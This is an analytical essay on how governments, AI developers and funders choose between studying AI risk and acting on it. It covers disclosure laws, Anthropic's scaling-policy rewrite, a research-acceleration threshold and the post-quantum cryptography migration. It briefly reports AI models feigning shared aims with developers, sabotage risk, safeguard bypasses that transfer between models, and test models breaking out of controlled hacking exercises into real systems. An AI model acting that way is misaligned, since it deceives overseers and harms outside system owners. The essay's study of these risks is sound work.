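| Publish a safety framework | SB 53, since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Which dangers a developer plans for, and how | Whether the plan would work |
| Report serious incidents | SB 53, within 15 days; RAISE Act, within 72 hours | How often systems fail in ways that matter | How likely a failure is to become a catastrophe |
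| Protect whistleblowers | SB 53 | Whether a company has left out something its staff know | Dangers that nobody in the company has noticed |
| Undergo a yearly independent audit | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Whether a developer's practice matches its account | Whether good practice is enough |

Incident reports are especially useful for problems that appear only when people use a system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

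Reports reveal much less about catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose developers report 20 serious incidents in a year. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 18 per cent, but if the chance were 1 in 10,000, the risk would be only 0.2 per cent. The reports give the number of incidents but not the chance that one will escalate, so two people could read the same reports and disagree about the risk by a factor of nearly a hundred. Detailed reports could narrow that disagreement by showing what stopped each incident from getting worse.

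The best deadline depends on what officials will do with the report. A 15-day deadline is fast enough for tracking trends. Even if the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by less than 8 per cent in 15 days. But the California report notes that a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. New York's 72-hour deadline could help other developers fix a shared weakness before many people exploit it, if officials pass on the warning. A yearly audit is much slower, and developers may have replaced the system by the time the auditors finish.

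Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to produce any reports, and there appears to be no public example of one that changed a regulator's decision. But companies' voluntary disclosures helped bring about SB 53 itself, which mainly requires more disclosure. Between the California report's draft in March 2025 and its final version in June, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. The final report cites both as signs that the evidence of danger had grown, and legislators based SB 53 on that report.

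### When disclosure falls short

A government can publish information about a danger instead of doing anything about it. The California report acknowledges this concern, which some scholars call "transparency washing", and its account of tobacco illustrates it. The warning on cigarette packets was a disclosure rule, and companies lobbied for a single mild sentence and against stronger warnings, such as a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Weak federal regulation then overrode state efforts to go further. A disclosure law for AI could also make politicians feel that they had dealt with the problem. The law would be more useful if it named in advance the findings that would lead to a stricter measure, like the triggers in London's flood plan.

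Officials may not read the reports, or may not know what to do with them. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the expert group saw difficulties in defining a reportable event and in giving the government enough resources to monitor the reports. A broad definition could overwhelm officials with trivial cases, while a narrow one might exclude the near misses they most need to learn about. A legislature that requires reports should therefore also pay for people to analyse them.

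Mandatory reporting can also discourage companies from looking for problems, since they need not report what they never find. American aviation partly avoids this by letting people report safety incidents confidentially to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator. Independent audits could help too, if auditors check how thoroughly a company has looked for problems.

The burden may also fall on the wrong companies. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups but could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047. The California expert group preferred a threshold based on the computing power used in training and cautioned against thresholds based on features of the company, such as its number of employees. But the group also noted that developers need less computing power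 over time to reach a given level of performance, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models. Open-weight developers face a further difficulty because they cannot easily see what people do with copies of their models. The group suggested that the websites hosting those models could publish the number of downloads or users instead.

### Does resilience pay off whatever the risk?

Some researchers would rely less on controlling AI models and more on preparing society for what people do with them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models and restricting access will be enough. They call societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. Better-protected computer networks and faster vaccine production,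 for example, would strengthen it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats resilience as a complement to controls on what AI systems can do.

Resilience may already be less neglected than Kapoor and colleagues suggest. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. The British government's 2026 package also gave more to defences than to AISI. But committing money doesn't immediately provide protection, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

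Resilience is attractive because it also helps with problems other than AI. A vaccine factory is useful in a natural pandemic, and a secure hospital network also keeps out human criminals. The case for resilience therefore depends less on settling the dispute over how dangerous AI is. In the two-state example, mitigation is worth buying only if the probability of high risk is above 0.39. If the same 20-unit mitigation also brings 10 units of benefits unrelated to AI, the threshold falls to 0.19. Mitigation is worth buying at any probability of high risk only when those other benefits reach 19.5 units, nearly its whole cost.

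With 10 units of other benefits, the government should mitigate when the probability of high risk is 0.3. Learning the true level of risk would still be worth 6.65 units, because there is a 70 per cent chance that risk is low, and the government would then save 9.5 units by not mitigating.

Resilience is also less useful against some dangers than others. Suppose it reduces the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth, perhaps because the main danger is AI escaping human control. If that chance is 0.3, resilience would prevent an expected loss of about 3 units, and its other benefits would have to cover the remaining 17 units of its cost. A government could reasonably still invest in it, but mostly for benefits unrelated to AI.

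The critics of SB 1047 may find resilience easier to support than limits on developers. Lofgren and Eshoo's proposal to control the physical tools for making weapons would protect people whether the weapon's designer used AI or a textbook. Kapoor and colleagues do not see resilience as a reason to stop studying AI. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, which could provide early warning of much faster progress. Even after a government has paid for every defence worth having for other reasons, it needs some estimate of the risk from AI to decide how much more to spend.

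## How have AI developers and funders chosen between study and action?

AI companies and the charities that fund safety work have had to choose between study and action without waiting for legislators. Five of their decisions are documented well enough to judge. For each, it matters whether the missing knowledge could have changed the decision, whether it would have come in time, and whether anyone could undo the decision.

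### Safeguards that depend on what a model can do

Since 2023, several AI companies have published frameworks that tie safeguards to their models' measured abilities. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the promise behind them. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. The level of ability that activates the promise is called a capability threshold, and it works like the triggers in London's flood plan.

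Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help from it, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

This kind of promise appeals to people who disagree about how soon the danger will come. Those who think AI will have the dangerous ability next year can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away can expect to pay for little more than testing. Companies can also forecast when they will reach the threshold and start work on the safeguards in time. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

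Measuring the ability is harder than writing the promise. The ideal experiment would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Most developers instead test models on easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous.

In the two-state example, suppose a model always passes such a test if risk is high and passes half the time if risk is low. A pass raises the probability of high risk from 0.3 to 0.46, which is enough to justify the 20-unit mitigation, so the test is worth about 2.2 units. As models improve, harmless ones pass more often. If a model passes 90 per cent of the time when risk is low, a pass raises the probability only to 0.32. The government should then do nothing, whatever the result, so the test no longer has any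 value for this decision.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI that automates AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### What Anthropic stopped promising

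Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its framework. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Versions before 2026 | Version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the safeguards | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low, whatever rivals do | Carry out a company plan, and recommend stricter measures to the whole industry |
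| If the safeguards are not ready | Pause deployment or development as needed | Free to pause, but with no general promise to do so |

The company still promises to try to follow the stricter recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

It also added requirements that Anthropic publish regular reports on the risk from all its models, including those it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals with deadlines. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls these goals "no hard commitments" but accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Anthropic has met some of the goals. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months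 early.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The next thresholds were likely to require protection against theft by governments, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without a pause that might last years. Some rivals would have treated that pause as an opportunity. Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. A company that stopped work at that point might only seem to be raising a false alarm.

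The old promise also put the company's staff under enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls, but a test is less informative when the people who run it have a strong reason to want one result.

Removing the penalty makes an honest answer easier to give, but it also makes the answer less useful, because fewer decisions depend on it. *Retroactive if-then commitments* argues that companies should behave as though they had written their conditions for pausing several years ago. AI systems have since done, or nearly done, things that people in 2020 might have named as reasons to pause, such as pretending to share their developers' aims. This doesn't prove that a pause was right, because conditions from 2020 might have been badly chosen.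 But a company that revises its conditions as they become harder to honor obviously stands to gain from the revision.

### Crossing a threshold in November 2026

The research threshold soon provided a test of the new policy. Anthropic will consider it crossed if AI makes two years' progress in one and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. If a normal year makes AI development 9 times more effective, through 3 times as much computing power and algorithms 3 times as efficient, a year at double speed makes it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective. The threshold would also be crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

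In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold of 2. METR had access to private figures, which implied a factor of 1.97 according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). With the 9-fold baseline, that would be a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. The difference matters for checking whether Anthropic kept its word, but it can hardly affect how dangerous the models are.

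Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the line by July. After reading METR's published findings, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the models now had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not settle the question. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers, which means evidence about a race can be dangerous to publish even when the public needs it to judge the risk.

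On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company bases this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models. Counting expectations makes sense because the research behind a higher test score is finished before the score rises. A week earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration in the past only after it happened.

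Knowing when Anthropic crossed the threshold could have decided whether it had to pause or slow down under its old policy, but it changes much less under the new one. Anthropic had launched its most ambitious security projects by April and finished the work on its filters in October. Both were among the measures it had planned for this threshold. In November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Anthropic could have reversed a pause by restarting its research, but it might not have recovered its lead.

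### Claude Opus 4 and the danger nobody could rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic had to act before it knew whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give novices significant help with chemical or biological weapons. Because it could not rule this out, it released the model with the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models with that ability, including filters on what users asked and what the model answered.

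Convincing evidence that the model was of little help would have made the extra safeguards unnecessary, but the company did not get it in time. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company had been unable to show that the risk was low and, despite a well-funded randomised trial, still had no compelling evidence that it was high. Waiting for an answer would have meant either withholding the model for most of a year or selling it without the safeguards.

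The main safeguard was also easy to reverse. A company can loosen a filter or exempt a trusted customer within days, but nobody can take back instructions that a user has already copied. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a good reason for some measures and a poor one for others. In the two-state example, the 20-unit mitigation is worth adopting only if the probability of high risk is above 0.39. For a 5-unit mitigation that worked equally well, the threshold would be 0.09. A developer who can say only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.4 should adopt the 5-unit version at once, but cannot tell whether the 20-unit version is worth adopting.

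Anthropic could act quickly because it had prepared, publishing plans in October 2024 for four layers of protection: checks on who was using a model, filters that worked during the conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding when someone got around the other three. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its filters so hard to evade without the pressure of a public commitment, because the work involved many departments with other priorities.

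Anthropic was less successful in preparing its security. In the month it adopted the safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated employees. Karnofsky thinks protecting against them in the time available would have been unrealistic. If he is right, a threshold meant to make Anthropic prepare also led it to narrow the standard it had to meet.

The safeguards took a great deal of staff time, and Karnofsky is unsure whether they were worth it. Concentrating on a few measures against the theft of model weights may also have drawn effort away from ordinary security. These doubts are about how much effort to put into each safeguard, not about whether Anthropic should have waited for the trial.

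### What Google DeepMind left for later

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues make a similar choice for whole categories of risk. They ruled out "observe and mitigate" for severe harm, so they chose to prepare in advance for the dangers of AI up to the level of the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of mental work. They left the novel risks of superintelligence for later.

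Shah and colleagues also prefer safeguards that developers could add to existing systems at short notice. Some other methods might offer firmer theoretical guarantees, but nobody knows whether they would be ready in time. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they accept rougher methods that they can use sooner, without first resolving their uncertainty about the date.

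Deferring action is supposed to be safe if AI abilities improve without sudden jumps, but they could still improve quickly. Shah and colleagues assume that abilities will not leap ahead when computing power and research effort rise gradually, but they assume nothing about how long each step will take. If AI speeds up research, many small steps could come in quick succession, leaving little time to respond to a warning.

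Suppose researchers have deferred work on a danger that is three steps away, and a defence takes two years to develop. If each step takes a year, they can wait until the danger is two steps away and still finish in time. If progress doubles in speed, the three steps take 18 months, and even starting today is too late. In November, Anthropic announced that it expected such a doubling. This weakens the case for deferring research, although the announcement concerns a different company and rests on forecasts that outsiders cannot check.

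Better knowledge of superintelligence could change which defences researchers work on, but it may come too late if AI progresses quickly, and Shah and colleagues treat the speed of progress as highly uncertain. They can reverse their decision to defer a topic at any time, but they will have lost the years in which nobody studied it. A small team working on the deferred risks would reduce that loss at modest cost.

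Their policy on misuse also places the burden of proof differently from Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. Shah and colleagues describe testing a model for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards only if the tests find any. Anthropic added safeguards because it could not show that the ability was absent. With a perfect test, the two rules would lead to the same choices. When results are inconclusive, the first rule risks leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and the second risks burdening a harmless one. The second rule is better when the safeguards impose little burden and the potential harm is severe.

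### Replacing encryption before anyone breaks it

On 5 December 2026, the rival companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced together that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public, but they would still move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later, and their critical systems even sooner.

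Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among eight companies that backed the American government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). This kind of cryptography uses mathematical problems that should be too hard even for quantum computers to solve. The government had made its call three days earlier, although the companies had not published any details of an attack. The companies say that the new US standards do not share the weaknesses their models found.

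Changing cryptography is slow, because an organisation has to find and update every program and device that uses the old methods. Cryptographers often plan for this with a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca. An organisation is already late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how many years its data must stay secret, *y* is how many years the change will take, and *z* is how many years remain before someone can break the old method. If the data must stay secret for five years and the change takes three, the organisation has to start eight years before the first successful attack. Cutting the change to six months shortens this only to five and a half years, because an eavesdropper can record messages today and decode them later. (The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses would allow this.)

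Nobody outside the two companies and the authorities knows how serious the weaknesses are or how soon others might find them. Knowing this would probably not change the direction of the policy, because organisations already needed to replace the old methods due to quantum computers. The discovery mainly affected the date. Organisations also could not rely on learning more in time, since a criminal or foreign government that found the same weaknesses would have good reason to keep quiet. Organisations that move early cannot recover the money they spend, and rushing may introduce mistakes. They can limit the risk from mistakes by using old and new methods together, so that an attacker has to break both.

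Study was valuable here because experts had already written the new standards, so a warning could lead straight to action. Without them, people would have learned from the same warning that they were in danger, but could have done little about it. The companies defend their testing by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time and that stopping legitimate research would not stop adversaries. They have an interest in this argument, and they have withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how much time the tests gained.

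### When the study does the harm

The cryptographic tests gave warning of weaknesses that perhaps nobody had known how to exploit. They also created a hazard, because at least two companies now knew something about the weaknesses and a thief might steal that knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models and keeping their methods secret.

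Other tests harmed people who had no part in them. The hacking exercises of 2026, for example, were meant to measure a danger under controlled conditions, but the controls failed and AI models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic later cited these incidents as a reason for raising its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for a category that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

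Good's theorem does not cover tests that can do harm themselves, so the expected harm has to be subtracted from the value of the information. The 80 per cent study in the two-state example was worth about 4.5 units, and a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 units, so a chance of about 0.45 per cent that the study would cause the catastrophe would cancel its value. The incidents of 2026 were far less serious than a catastrophe. But tests of more capable models will provide more valuable information and could also do more damage, so evaluators need stronger isolation as the models improve.

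These incidents show that developers should ask the three questions about tests too. They are not a reason to stop testing, since releasing an untested model would expose many more people to the same behaviour. A test that could change a decision is worth running once the evaluators have cut its connections to the outside world, which usually takes far less effort than repairing the damage. If the result could not change any decision, the test is not worth even a small risk to outsiders.

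### How funders divide their money

A funder can pay for forecasts of AI's risks, tests of AI systems, or research to make them safer. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that work on a particular danger is usually more effective shortly before the danger arrives, when people can see what it looks like. But some work is more valuable early: choosing a direction for the field, improving one's own skills, attracting more people, and starting research that has to be done in sequence. Ord therefore favoured more of this groundwork in the following decade and more research on specific risks in later decades.

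That first decade ended in 2024. By Ord's reasoning, a funder should now spend a larger share on addressing the dangers themselves than it would have in 2014, even if it is no more certain how large they are. The case is stronger if powerful AI arrives sooner than people expected in 2014.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt added a reason to concentrate on early dangers. If AI arrives soon, only today's small group can work on its risks beforehand, whereas many more people will have done so if it arrives late. Extra work usually brings diminishing returns, so one more person makes more difference in the smaller group.

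An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance of powerful AI arriving soon, when only 10 people will have worked on its risks, and a 90 per cent chance of it arriving late, when 1,000 will have. If each doubling of the workforce brings the same benefit, the value of one more person is proportional to the probability of the scenario divided by the number of people:

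- preparing for early arrival: 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01
- preparing for late arrival: 0.9 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0009

One more person working on early arrival, the less likely scenario, is worth 11 times as much as one more working on the alternative. Early arrival remains the better choice until its probability falls below about 1 per cent. On these numbers, a forecast that raised the probability from 10 to 30 per cent, or lowered it to 3, would not change what the next person should work on.

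People have recently disputed whether forecasting deserves so much charitable money. Critics object that forecasters often say they have informed important decisions without showing that the decisions changed, or changed for the better. Supporters, some of whom run forecasting organisations, reply that much of their influence is on governments and AI companies and has to stay confidential. They compare forecasting to other research that serves the public in ways that are hard to trace. They also argue that when charities and governments are spending billions on AI policy, it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on getting a clearer view.

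Confidentiality may be a good reason for the lack of evidence, but a funder still has no evidence to use. One public example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Forecasters expected AI to master most existing tests within a few years, and progress on those tests did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, decided to pay for better tests partly because of these results. The tournament was useful for showing which measurements were worth making, rather than for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

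Forecasts of what a particular measure would achieve may be the most useful kind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei runs Anthropic and has a commercial reason to believe that careful companies can build AI safely, but the point holds for anyone who has to choose what to do. A single probability of catastrophe averages over choices that people have not yet made. A funder deciding between two safeguards needs to know how much each would lower that probability. Supporters of forecasting report that decision makers often find such estimates the most helpful.

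AI systems may soon make forecasts much cheaper, which weakens the case for large grants to human panels and strengthens the case for checking which forecasters, human or AI, have been right. A funder can redirect a one-year grant when the results come in, but a field of safety researchers takes years to train, so the funder has to start paying for them before it knows how many it will need.
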